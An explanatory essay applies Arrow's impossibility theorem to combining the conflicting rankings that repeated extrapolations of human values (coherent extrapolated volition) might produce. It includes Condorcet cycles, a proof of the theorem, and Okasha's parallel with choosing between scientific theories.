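# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the aggregation of extrapolated values

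## Value extrapolation and the problem of several endpoints

Value extrapolation means working out what someone would value after idealized reflection, with better information and better reasoning than they have now. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed using these extrapolated values as a source of goals for very capable systems, instead of people's current wishes or a moral code written by programmers. The proposal runs into trouble if reflection can reach more than one endpoint. An AI that simulates the reflection many times, or for many people, may end up with several conflicting orderings of possible futures, but it needs one ordering to act on. Combining many orderings into one is a problem in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The best-known result in that field is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

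### From wishes to extrapolated wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but fails to help him. In one sense, Fred wanted box B all along. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition", and identifying it here requires correcting only one of his beliefs.

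Other cases need more extrapolation. In one, Fred decides to kill Steve on the grounds that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred lost his hatred, as he hopes to some day, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. In another, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and is asked how to program an AI. He would need years of education to form an opinion, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he had become.

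Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same treatment to humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would then act on the wishes that support one another. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting instruction. The AI would first use it to find out what humanity wants instead of CEV, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all.

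Philosophers proposed a similar idea earlier in ideal-advisor theories, which hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would advise it. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) retells Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is gin. The desire would vanish if they learned of the mistake, so it gives them no reason to drink. These theories define a person's good or reasons, whereas CEV is a procedure for a machine to approximate. The procedure can be rougher than a definition, but it has to produce something the machine can act on.

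The main argument for having a machine extrapolate human values is that simpler plans might turn out badly. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an enormously powerful genie that enforces to the letter any moral theory it is given. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. Told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that nobody has yet written down a theory whose full enforcement people would welcome, and they recommend looking to idealized preferences instead.

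The genie's literal-mindedness fits a goal written as a formula better than it fits current language models, which handle ordinary instructions with a good deal of common sense. Yudkowsky's own reasons depend less on literal-mindedness. He argues that human motivation has hundreds of components, so a list of ten principles would leave out the rest even if the machine understood all ten perfectly. Moral opinion has also improved within living memory, so a code fixed today would probably preserve some practice that later generations will find monstrous. And the programmers are as fallible as anyone, with no special standing to settle humanity's future by their own judgment.

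Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept CEV's premise that an AI should answer to an idealized target and not to the preferences people reveal in practice. But they object that CEV requires someone to solve the whole extrapolation problem first, and they would rather train systems for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Part of that unsolved problem is deciding what to do when extrapolation gives more than one answer.

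### Why the endpoints differ

A run is one execution of an extrapolation procedure. It starts from a particular person and follows a particular path of reflection, defined by which arguments the person considers, in what order, and with what information. It ends in an endpoint ranking, which orders possible futures from best to worst.

Extrapolations that start from different people may reach different endpoints simply because the people differ. Yudkowsky expected reflection to shrink these differences, since many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that the parties would disown, but he did not count on it to remove them. He took seriously the possibility that humanity would settle into one bloc of 80 per cent and another of 20, and he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent.

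A single person can also have several endpoints, though this is less obvious. Yudkowsky calls this "spread". Someone may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random or that nobody can compute. Wanting a banana matters little, but what kind of person someone wants to become can be uncertain in the same way, and that affects every later decision. Yudkowsky expected that Fred would write different AIs depending on the course his education took.

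The order in which arguments arrive is one likely cause, and there is evidence that it influences even people trained in philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, put moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to put a man in the boxcar's path, either by pushing him or by dropping him through a trapdoor. Respondents saw the two puzzles in random order, and the order changed the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as those of the other respondents. Half of the respondents were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case,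 and had to wait 15 seconds before each question. The effect was no smaller in this group, or among philosophers who reported expertise on these very puzzles.

Fifteen seconds is far short of idealized reflection, and someone who had weighed every argument in every order might not show the order effect. But in an earlier experiment, from 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order could also affect the general principles people endorsed. The cases philosophers judged first partly determined whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative, and the pattern varied between principles. If it holds up, it suggests how a small difference early in a run could grow, because a person who has accepted a principle uses it to judge whatever comes afterwards.

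Full information can also lead the same person to conflicting ideal selves. Horne imagines an agent called Greenie, who wants health, friendship and stimulating work, and who very strongly wants to protect the environment. Full information leaves many lives open to her, so one idealized Greenie is a conservationist and another, with the same starting desires, is an eco-terrorist. The terrorist despises the conservationist for doing so little for the cause they share, and the conservationist is horrified by the violence. The example is invented, so it shows that such a split is conceivable but not how common it would be. Horne's remedy is to let the actual, unidealized person choose which ideal self to trust. That may be right for someone deciding how to live, but an AI that used this remedy would be relying on the judgment that extrapolation was supposed to improve, a worry that Horne also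 raises.

Yudkowsky also mentions that the outcome could depend on the program's random seeds, and that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation might lead to different stable results. He would accept any of these results, provided it led to a good place to live. That reply works only if every endpoint is tolerable when judged by the values reached at the others.

A collection of runs closely resembles an electorate when the runs start from different people, but much less so when they all start from one person. A voter may misstate a preference to get a better result, whereas a machine computes a run and reads the ranking off the end, so insincerity is not a concern. An electorate has a given membership, but a programmer can repeat runs at will, so their number depends on how much computing power is available. Runs of one person also share a starting point, which is some reason to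 expect similar endpoints, though the case of Greenie is a reason not to rely on this. Throwing away a citizen's ballot wrongs the citizen, but ignoring a run wrongs no one, unless the simulation is so detailed that it is itself a person, a possibility that troubled Yudkowsky. The reason for counting one person's runs equally is that nobody knows which path of reflection deserves more trust.

### Three runs and a circle

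In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the task as overlaying humanity's possible reflective equilibria and taking whatever has "the most coherent support" among them. (A reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict.) A machine needs a more exact specification. The framework in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* provides most of it, with runs of the extrapolation replacing voters.

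A ranking is a complete and transitive ordering. An ordering is complete if, for any two options, it places one above the other or puts them level. It is transitive if, whenever x stands at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x stands at least as high as z. A profile (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) lists the endpoint rankings from n runs, one for each run. An aggregation rule is a function F that turns every profile it accepts into one combined ranking, R = F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ). This definition is stricter than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which does not require the output to be complete or transitive. Both properties are required here because the AI needs one ordering to act on.

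Suppose three extrapolation runs start from the same person, who compares three futures in each run. Future A has a large population at moderate welfare, future B has a smaller population at high welfare, and future C has few people and much wild nature. In run 1, the person comes to care most about total welfare and ranks the futures A, B, C, from best to worst. In run 2, the person puts the quality of each life first, considers crowding the worst fault a world can have, and ranks them B, C, A. In run 3, the person values wild nature above everything, prefers more people to fewer where most wild nature is gone, and ranks them C, A, B. None of the three runs need contain a mistake of fact or logic.

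The obvious way to combine the runs' rankings is pairwise majority, which compares futures two at a time and places one above the other if more runs rank it higher.

| Contest | Run 1 prefers | Run 2 prefers | Run 3 prefers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The majority ranks A above B and B above C, so transitivity requires A to rank above C, but the majority ranks C above A. Each individual ranking is transitive, yet the majority preference forms a cycle. Nicolas de Condorcet described this result in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox. Pairwise majority therefore fails the stricter definition of an aggregation rule if it must accept this profile, because it gives a result for every pair but the results do not form a ranking.

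An AI that tried to act on this cycle of majority preferences would never settle on a future. Suppose it is working towards C. Two of the three runs rank B above C, so it switches to B; two rank A above B, so it switches to A; and two rank C above A, so it returns to C, having used up whatever resources the switches required. A knockout would end the process, but the order of the contests would determine the winner. If A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins. Yudkowsky's tolerance of multiple endpoints does not solve the problem either, because each of the three futures ranks last in one of the runs.

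More runs may not break the circle. If 3,000 runs divide evenly among the same three rankings, each majority is 2,000 to 1,000. An uneven division changes the margins, but the circle remains as long as each ranking accounts for less than half of the runs.

Such profiles may well be uncommon. Without ties, three futures can be ranked in six orders, so three runs can produce 216 profiles, and only 12 yield a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that share would rise with the number of runs and options if all profiles were equally likely, though even small systematic departures from that assumption can make circles much rarer. Runs from one starting point are unlikely to produce all profiles equally often. But an AI that does not know in advance where its runs will end still needs a procedure for the 12 profiles that yield a circle, unless it acts only where the runs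 agree.

Pairwise majority is only one candidate. With six possible combined rankings for each of the 216 profiles, there are 6²¹⁶ aggregation rules for this tiny problem, a number with 169 digits. Some are useless, such as the rule that copies run 1 whatever the others contain, or the rule that returns A, B, C every time. Does any of the remaining rules always produce a ranking and still give the runs reasonable influence over it?

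## The view that Arrow's theorem applies: conditions and proof

The answer is no, if reasonable influence means meeting Arrow's four modest conditions. Three of them require a rule to accept every profile, to rank one future above another whenever every run does, and to order any two futures based only on how the runs order those two. Only three of the 6²¹⁶ rules meet these conditions. One copies run 1, one copies run 2 and one copies run 3, so all three break the fourth condition, which forbids a dictator.

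Arrow proved that for any finite number of runs and three or more options, a rule that always returns a complete and transitive ranking cannot meet all four conditions. Allowing ties in the combined ranking does not avoid this result. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, shows that such a rule never produces a tie when the runs' rankings contain none, provided it respects unanimity and compares options pair by pair. Someone who combines endpoint rankings must therefore give up at least one of Arrow's requirements or give the rule more information than rankings.

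### The theorem as an objection to CEV

Luke Muehlhauser, co-author of the genie example, posted *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on the forum LessWrong under the username lukeprog (2011). He asked what an AI should do if it had extrapolated everyone's values and they still conflicted. In his scenario, the simulated people come to agree about the facts because they have become ideal reasoners. By a theorem of Robert Aumann's, ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know one another's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. But the theorem covers only beliefs, and the simulated people's preferences do not converge.

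Muehlhauser proposed four criteria for the AI's final values. No single person's preferences should dictate what the AI does. Given the same choices and the same utility function, it should always make the same decisions. If everyone prefers one action to another, so should the AI. And if the group prefers A to B, adding an option C should not change that. He cited Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone could not satisfy all four, and sought a solution in the strength of preferences, which he thought neuroscience could measure.

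His list differs slightly from Arrow's. It omits the condition that the rule must accept every profile. Every function meets his criterion about making the same decisions, since a function returns the same output for the same input. His last criterion concerns a change in the list of options, whereas Arrow's condition keeps the list fixed and concerns a change in how the runs rank C. Using Arrow's own conditions, which are no less attractive, easily fixes these errors, but the differences matter to anyone deciding which condition to give up.

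An anonymous writer on the same forum went further in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), suggesting that the theorem may be "one of the strongest objections against CEV". Citing a later theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, the writer rejected the idea that taking strength of preference into account would avoid the problem. The writer was also reluctant to give up transitivity, because an AI with circular preferences would accept a series of bets that together guaranteed a loss. Giving up independence seemed more feasible to the writer.

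Several readers doubted that the objection was so serious. jacobt replied that a procedure can violate Arrow's criteria without causing a catastrophe. For example, deciding everything by a worldwide vote in which people score the options would be imperfect, but it probably would not threaten human survival. Qiaochu Yuan warned that theorems often no longer hold when someone relaxes their assumptions even slightly. Yudkowsky remarked that when a sensible procedure violates an axiom in a theorem of this kind, the axiom often "turns out to not be super morally appealing".

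The reply about catastrophe is correct as far as it goes, since Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has some defect but not how much harm the defect does. Yuan's warning has less force here, because versions of the theorem still hold when its conditions are weakened considerably. Yudkowsky's remark is the one to test, by asking why anyone would want each condition when the inputs are runs of an extrapolation rather than citizens' votes.

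### Why want each condition?

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept every logically possible profile. If runs may rank futures as tied, each run can order three futures in 13 ways, so a rule for three runs has to handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow imposed the condition because whoever chooses the rule does not yet know what people prefer. The designers of an extrapolating AI know even less, because they write the rule before the runs, which are meant to discover values that nobody can predict.

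If the designers waited until the runs had finished and then picked a rule to suit the conflicting rankings, choosing the rule might amount to choosing the future. Their own values would then decide the outcome, which Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation largely to prevent.

Ignorance does not make every profile plausible, though. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Adler gives an example in which the rankings seem predictable. His three options differ only in whether they involve torturing no babies, 10 babies or 100,000. It is hard to believe that any well-informed and impartial person would rank torturing 100,000 babies first. He contrasts this with a choice between causing some people physical harm, a substantial loss of liberty, or pain. Ordinary moral thinkers disagree about these, so it is easier to imagine idealized ones ranking them in any order.

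As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a typical proof of Arrow's theorem works if there are three options that the runs can rank in every possible way, even if their rankings of the other options are predictable. Futures that trade population against welfare and wild nature seem like plausible candidates for these three.

The requirement that the output be a complete and transitive ranking comes from the AI's need to act, as the circle of three futures showed. Arrow added in 1963 that transitivity makes a choice independent of the path that leads to it. The economist Charles Plott later found that path independence requires only "better than" to be transitive, not "level with". Relaxing the requirement this way gains little, because Allan Gibbard proved that every rule that does so while keeping Arrow's other requirements creates an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group of runs that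 gets its way whenever its members agree, and any one member can stop the combined ranking from going against it. If the rule treats all runs equally, the oligarchy has to include all of them, so one dissenting run among thousands could keep a future from ranking above another.

Weak Pareto requires that if every run ranks one future strictly above another, the combined ranking does too. Arrow thought that nobody could dispute this condition for citizens except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Similarly, if every run's reflection ends with B ranked above A, but the AI ranks A above B, then the AI's ranking reflects something other than extrapolated values. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which that person's preferences prevail. This conflict is a real problem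 if the runs start from different people, but it hardly arises if they all start from one person.

A dictator, in Arrow's sense, is a run whose every strict preference becomes the combined ranking's preference, whatever the other runs contain. A run may happen to agree with the combined ranking on every pair in the actual profile, which is harmless, just as a voter may happen to be on the winning side of every vote. A dictator would prevail even in profiles where all the other runs opposed it. If run 1,417 of 3,000 were the dictator, nothing about it would justify overruling the other 2,999, since it differs from run 1,418 only in its random seed or in the order in which the person met two arguments.

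The same thought supports the stronger condition of anonymity, which requires that swapping the rankings of two runs leave the result unchanged. If runs 1,417 and 1,418 exchange endpoints, the ensemble still contains the same endpoints in the same numbers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, defend the condition in a related problem, where the inputs are people's idealized preferences between living one person's life and living another's. They call it an innocuous strengthening of the ban on dictators, since a rule should not treat an individual's mere identity as relevant. Anonymity also rules out lesser privileges, such as counting run 1 twice.

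Independence requires that if each run orders two futures the same way in one profile as in another, the two combined rankings also order those futures the same way. The following two profiles agree on A and C because, in both, run 1 ranks A above C, and runs 2 and 3 rank C above A.

| | Circle | No circle |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Run 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Run 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

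In the right-hand profile, the majorities give the ranking B, C, A. A rule that follows the majorities whenever they give a ranking, and does something else when they form a circle, therefore places C above A in this profile. By independence, it must also place C above A in the circle. The same argument with the futures relabelled shows that it must place A above B and B above C there too, so its output is itself a circle and not a ranking. No rule can therefore satisfy independence while departing from pairwise majority only where the majorities form a circle.

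Two of the usual arguments for independence do not carry over from elections to runs. Arrow argued that a society can observe people's preferences only among the options that are actually available, but a machine can read an entire endpoint ranking. Others have argued that voting methods without independence give people a reason to misstate their preferences, but this cannot happen with runs.

The remaining argument for independence is that two futures should be compared on their own merits. Adler considers a government choosing between a policy that makes people happier but limits their choices and one that gives them more liberty but makes them less happy. He says it would be odd if the truth about which is better depended on whether the government was also considering a health policy. This is a good argument about the policies, but a less direct one about a rule that uses only rankings,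 because where a run ranks the health policy might indicate how much weight it gives to liberty. The case for independence is therefore narrower here than in politics.

### The proof

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku 2022) gives a short proof that follows one of Sen's. The proof takes a rule that meets all the conditions except the ban on dictators, and shows that some run must be a dictator. It does this by finding smaller and smaller groups of runs that can settle a question by themselves.

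A set of runs is decisive for x over y if the combined ranking places x above y whenever every run in the set does, however the remaining runs rank the options. The set is decisive if this holds for every pair of options. A set is weakly decisive for x over y if the combined ranking places x above y whenever every run in the set does and all the remaining runs rank y above x. One profile is enough to establish weak decisiveness because, by independence, the combined ranking of x and y is the same in every other profile where the runs divide over x and y in the same way.

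The proof begins by showing that power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a set D is weakly decisive for A over B. Consider a profile in which every run in D has the ranking A, B, C, while every other run puts B at the top and orders A and C in any way at all. The combined ranking then has three features:

- It places A above B, because D is weakly decisive for A over B and all the other runs disagree with D about this pair.
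- It places B above C, by weak Pareto, because every run does.
- It places A above C, by transitivity.

However the runs outside D ranked A and C, A ended above C. By independence, the position of B in each run's ranking does not affect this. So A ends above C in every profile in which all members of D rank A above C. D is therefore fully decisive for A over C, although it started with only weak power over a different pair.

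This argument replaced the lower option in the pair, turning "A over B" into "A over C". A similar one replaces the upper option. Suppose every run in D ranks B above A and A above C, while every other run ranks B above A and puts C anywhere. The combined ranking places B above A by weak Pareto and A above C because D is decisive for that pair, so it places B above C. The other runs can rank B and C in either order, so D is decisive for B over C.

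Alternating the two moves takes D through all the pairs: A over C, B over C, B over A, C over A, C over B and finally A over B, now with full power. If there are more than three options, the same moves bring in the others. So a set that can impose its preference on one pair when everyone else opposes it can impose its preference on every pair.

We next show that any decisive set of two or more runs contains a smaller decisive set. The argument uses Condorcet's circle again, as Grossi also points out in a version of the proof. We split the decisive set D into two groups, G and H, with at least one run in each, and assign the three rankings from the circle as follows.

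| Runs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Group G | A, B, C |
| Group H | B, C, A |
| All runs outside D | C, A, B |

Every run in D ranks B above C, and D is decisive, so the combined ranking places B above C. By completeness, it must also rank A against B. If it places A below B, then H is weakly decisive for B over A, because only the runs in H rank B above A and all the others rank A above B. Otherwise, A is level with B or above it, and since B is above C, transitivity puts A above C. Only the runs in G rank A above C, so G is weakly decisive for A over C. In either case, the spreading argument extends weak decisiveness over one pair to full decisiveness over every pair, so one of the two smaller groups is decisive.

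If runs 1 and 2 form the decisive set and run 3 is outside it, this profile is the circle of three runs. Any ranking must contradict one of the circle's three majorities. Runs 1 and 2 together secure B over C, so the ranking must contradict one of the other two majorities, which means that a single run's preference prevails over the opposite preference of both other runs.

By weak Pareto, the set of all runs is decisive. Any decisive set with more than one run can be split to yield a smaller decisive set, so repeated splitting ends at a single decisive run, which is a dictator. With 3,000 runs, this takes at most 12 steps if each split is as even as possible.

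Which run is the dictator depends on the rule, and the rule's designer need not have intended to favour any run. Every condition is needed, since dropping any one of them allows rules without a dictator. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C violates only weak Pareto. Pairwise majority violates only the requirement that the result be a ranking. The Borda count, which gives a future one point for each future ranked below it and adds the points over all runs, violates only independence.

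### Why more runs do not help

The theorem holds for 3 billion simulation runs as well as for 3, so the problem is not due to sampling error and more runs would not solve it. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) contains a similar impossibility theorem for rules that use only a sample of a population. Its proof also relies on a spreading argument, in which part of the population gets its way with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows, so a bigger sample does not avoid the impossibility.

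The proof does fail if the number of runs is infinite, because an infinite set can go on shrinking for ever without reaching a single run. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules then meet all of Arrow's conditions. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains what these rules are like, using a result that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann published in 1972. Under any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence, the decisive sets form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter, a family of sets with these properties:

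- The set of all runs belongs to the family, and the empty set does not.
- Any set that contains a member of the family is also a member.
- The runs that two members have in common form a member.
- Whenever someone divides the runs into two groups, exactly one of the groups is a member.

For a finite number of runs, the only families like this consist of all the sets that contain one particular run, which is the dictator. Infinitely many runs allow other families, but these concentrate power almost as much. If we divide the runs into 1,000 groups, the properties above imply that exactly one group is decisive, so when its members agree, the other 999 groups have no effect. If we divide that group into 1,000 again, exactly one of the smaller groups is decisive. Greaves and Lederman point out that if groups have measurable shares of the whole, then for any share, however small, some group with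 a smaller share can determine the overall ordering. They regard such "invisible dictators" as no better than visible ones.

An AI could not use these rules in any case, because any actual ensemble of runs is finite and a machine could not carry out the rule that would work for an idealized infinite one. The usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are not enough to prove that the required ultrafilters exist, so nobody can simply write one down. Eastaugh also reports a result by Mihara about a society with one member for every natural number, in which the possible coalitions are the sets that a computer can list and check. Any rule for this society that meets Arrow's conditions would contain enough information to determine which computer programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

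### Endpoints as what is right, or as evidence of it

Whether we should accept the conditions depends partly on how the endpoint rankings relate to what is better. Adler starts from ideal-advisor theories of morality, on which one option is better than another because a community of rational, well-informed and impartial advisors would prefer it. On this constitutive reading, there is no further fact for the advisors to discover or get wrong. On the evidential reading, something else makes one future better than another, and the rankings are evidence about it, as several thermometer readings are evidence about the temperature.

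The strongest support for weak Pareto comes from the constitutive reading. If the advisors' preferences determine whether B is better than A, the advisors cannot all be mistaken in preferring B. Adler derives anonymity from the same reading, since each member of the community has an equal part in determining what is right. He accepts independence more tentatively, because of the example about government policies.

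His reason for wanting a rule to handle many profiles differs from Arrow's. He compares the rule to a law of nature that links facts about psychology to facts about morality. The law that salt dissolves in water covers salt that nobody ever puts in water, and a moral rule should likewise determine what would have been better if the advisors had preferred something else. But the rule needs to cover only profiles that could occur, and a designer's inability to predict where reflection will end does not show that it could end anywhere. On this reading, unrestricted domain is a claim about what idealized people can value, and it may be false.

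The constitutive reading does not support completeness. Adler drops completeness, allowing that two options may be neither equally good nor one better than the other, and finds a rule that satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and independence on every profile. Greaves and Lederman also think completeness is too strong a requirement in their own problem. The best case for applying the theorem therefore relies on the constitutive reading for weak Pareto, anonymity and some support for independence, and on the AI's practical need to choose for completeness. An opponent can accept one of these reasons and question the other.

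Adler's advisors also differ from runs because they are existing people, each with one idealized ranking. If an AI simulates one person's reflection 1,000 times and another's only once, weighting advisors equally gives the two people equal weight. Weighting runs equally would let the programmer multiply someone's influence by repeating the simulation. For runs that start from different people, the constitutive reading therefore supports anonymity between people, and supports anonymity between runs only if everyone has the same number of runs.

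The evidential reading supports fewer of Arrow's conditions. Adler points out that if preferences are only evidence of moral facts, some people may have special expertise, in which case anonymity is unwarranted. A run in which the person considered the arguments in many different orders might deserve more trust than one whose endpoint depended on which argument came first. Even the ban on dictators would lapse if one run were known to be perfectly reliable, because it would then be sensible to follow that run. Unanimity remains strong evidence if the runs err independently, but runs of one program might share a flaw that could make them all wrong.

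Independence fares worst of Arrow's conditions. Grossi sets out a model that goes back to Condorcet, in which there is a true ranking and each run judges each pair of options correctly with the same probability, greater than one half. The model treats these judgments as statistically independent, which is only an approximation for runs that end in transitive rankings. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand to be the true one, the best estimate is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, totaled across all runs. The Kemeny rule selects this ranking.

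Grossi illustrates it with 60 rankings, which can stand for 60 runs. From best to worst, 23 rank the futures ABC, 17 BCA, 10 CAB, 8 CBA, and 2 BAC. The majorities form a cycle, with A ahead of B by 33 to 27, B ahead of C by 42 to 18, and C ahead of A by 35 to 25. The Kemeny rule selects BCA, which has 76 pairwise disagreements with the 60 rankings, while the next-best ranking, ABC, has 80. In effect, the rule treats the narrowest majority, for A over B, as the most likely to be mistaken.

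Suppose that C drops to the bottom of every ranking, while each run still ranks A and B in the same order as before. The circle disappears, and the Kemeny rule follows the majority of 33 to 27 and places A above B, reversing its earlier order. This reversal violates independence, but someone who treats the runs as evidence should welcome it, because in the original profile the judgments about C were evidence about A and B.

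## Why the theorem needs no voters: Okasha's application to scientific theories

The Kemeny rule treats runs as fallible instruments, not as citizens with a right to a say. Arrow had citizens in mind, but his proof uses only a finite list of rankings, so it works the same way whether the rankings come from people, measuring devices or principles. However, the reasons for accepting Arrow's conditions may depend on where the rankings come from, so those reasons need checking again.

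Theorists had already applied the result to problems without voters. The philosopher Michael Morreau mentions work on how a single person forms preferences, and a 1986 application to industrial decisions by Arrow and Hervé Raynaud. The most useful comparison comes from the philosophy of science, where Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replaced voters with the criteria for a good scientific theory and defended each of Arrow's conditions without appealing to democracy.

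### Kuhn's missing algorithm

Okasha's starting point is a claim by Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn had said there that choices between rival theories "cannot be resolved by proof", and critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, replied that scientists do share standards, and he named five:

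- **Accuracy:** the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** its consequences extend far beyond what its inventors designed it to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

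These standards can conflict, and each is somewhat vague. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion, where Ptolemy's needed two, but calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system.

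Even when scientists judge only by accuracy, one theory can do better in some areas and its rival in others. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree about this without breaking any rule of science.

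Kuhn considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five standards, but seldom or never sufficient by itself. Two scientists who accept all five may therefore weight them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. This is what Kuhn meant by saying that there is no neutral algorithm for theory choice. Okasha stresses that Kuhn was denying the existence of a *unique* algorithm. Kuhn thought there were many, all equally defensible.

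### Criteria in place of voters

Okasha deals with vagueness by splitting any vague criterion into precise ones. In the Copernican case, simplicity becomes two criteria, economy of mathematical apparatus and ease of computation. The criteria must still be weighted, and this problem has the same form as Arrow's. Each criterion yields a ranking of the theories, and the scientist wants one overall ranking. The first two columns below show Okasha's mapping, and the third adds the corresponding parts of value extrapolation.

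| Election | Theory choice | Value extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Criterion, such as simplicity | Run |
| Candidate | Theory | Possible future |
| Voter's order of preference | Ranking of the theories by one criterion | Endpoint ranking |
| Election result | Overall ranking of the theories | Combined ranking |

Suppose three theories rank, from best to worst, T₁, T₂, T₃ on accuracy; T₂, T₃, T₁ on simplicity; and T₃, T₁, T₂ on scope. A scientist who follows the majority of criteria on each pair will prefer T₁ to T₂, T₂ to T₃, and T₃ to T₁, which is the same cycle as in the example of the AI with its three futures.

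Some criteria may not give a complete ranking. For example, if one theory has wider scope than another only when it has all of the other's logical consequences and more, then many pairs of theories are not comparable. Okasha regards completeness as a reasonable idealization, and he also shows that his argument hardly depends on it. We can count incomparable theories as level. "Level with" may then no longer be transitive, but "better than" still is, and Arrow's theorem needs no more than that from the individual rankings. So an AI would still face Arrow's theorem if some runs ended with the person unable to compare certain futures.

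Okasha supports Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain on the ground that a scientist needs an overall verdict however the criteria rank the theories. He allows for an exception if two criteria are linked. If every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, for example, one ranking would be the reverse of the other, and many profiles could never occur. Morreau later objected that the simplicity ranking of given theories could not have been different. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha conceded the point but replied that impossibility results also hold for many restricted sets of profiles.

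Weak Pareto seems undeniable to Okasha, since a theory that is better than its rival on every criterion, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, must be better overall. The argument for applying the condition to citizens was that a society should not deny people what they all want, whereas the argument for applying it to theories is that nobody could give a reason for preferring the rival.

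The ban on dictators also has a different justification when the theorem is applied to scientific theories. If simplicity were a dictator, a simpler theory would always rank above a more complex one, however badly it fitted the data. Anyone who thinks the other criteria are relevant will reject such a rule, whatever they think about the equality of citizens.

Okasha defends independence with an example in which T₁ is simpler than T₂ and has wider scope, but T₂ is more accurate. If the rule ranks T₁ higher here, it must do so whenever the criteria order the two theories this way, whatever other theories scientists are considering. He finds this intuitive because a rational choice should not depend on irrelevant factors. This is his weakest defence, since it assumes that the positions of other theories are irrelevant.

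### Too many rules or none

If the four conditions are reasonable for theory choice, no acceptable rule exists for three or more theories. Okasha contrasts this result, which leaves "nothing at all", with the "embarrassment of riches" that Kuhn saw.

Both positions conflict with an ideal that Okasha associates with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, on which two rational people with the same total evidence must reach the same conclusions. If there are too many acceptable rules, we can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that rational scientists may use different rules. Neither response helps if there are no acceptable rules, because adding conditions cannot restore a rule that the minimal conditions have excluded, and scientists would have no acceptable rules to choose from.

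Okasha favours Amartya Sen's way out of Arrow's problem, which is to give the rule for choosing theories more information than rankings. This may lead to Kuhn's problem, because it makes many rules acceptable and someone then has to choose among them.

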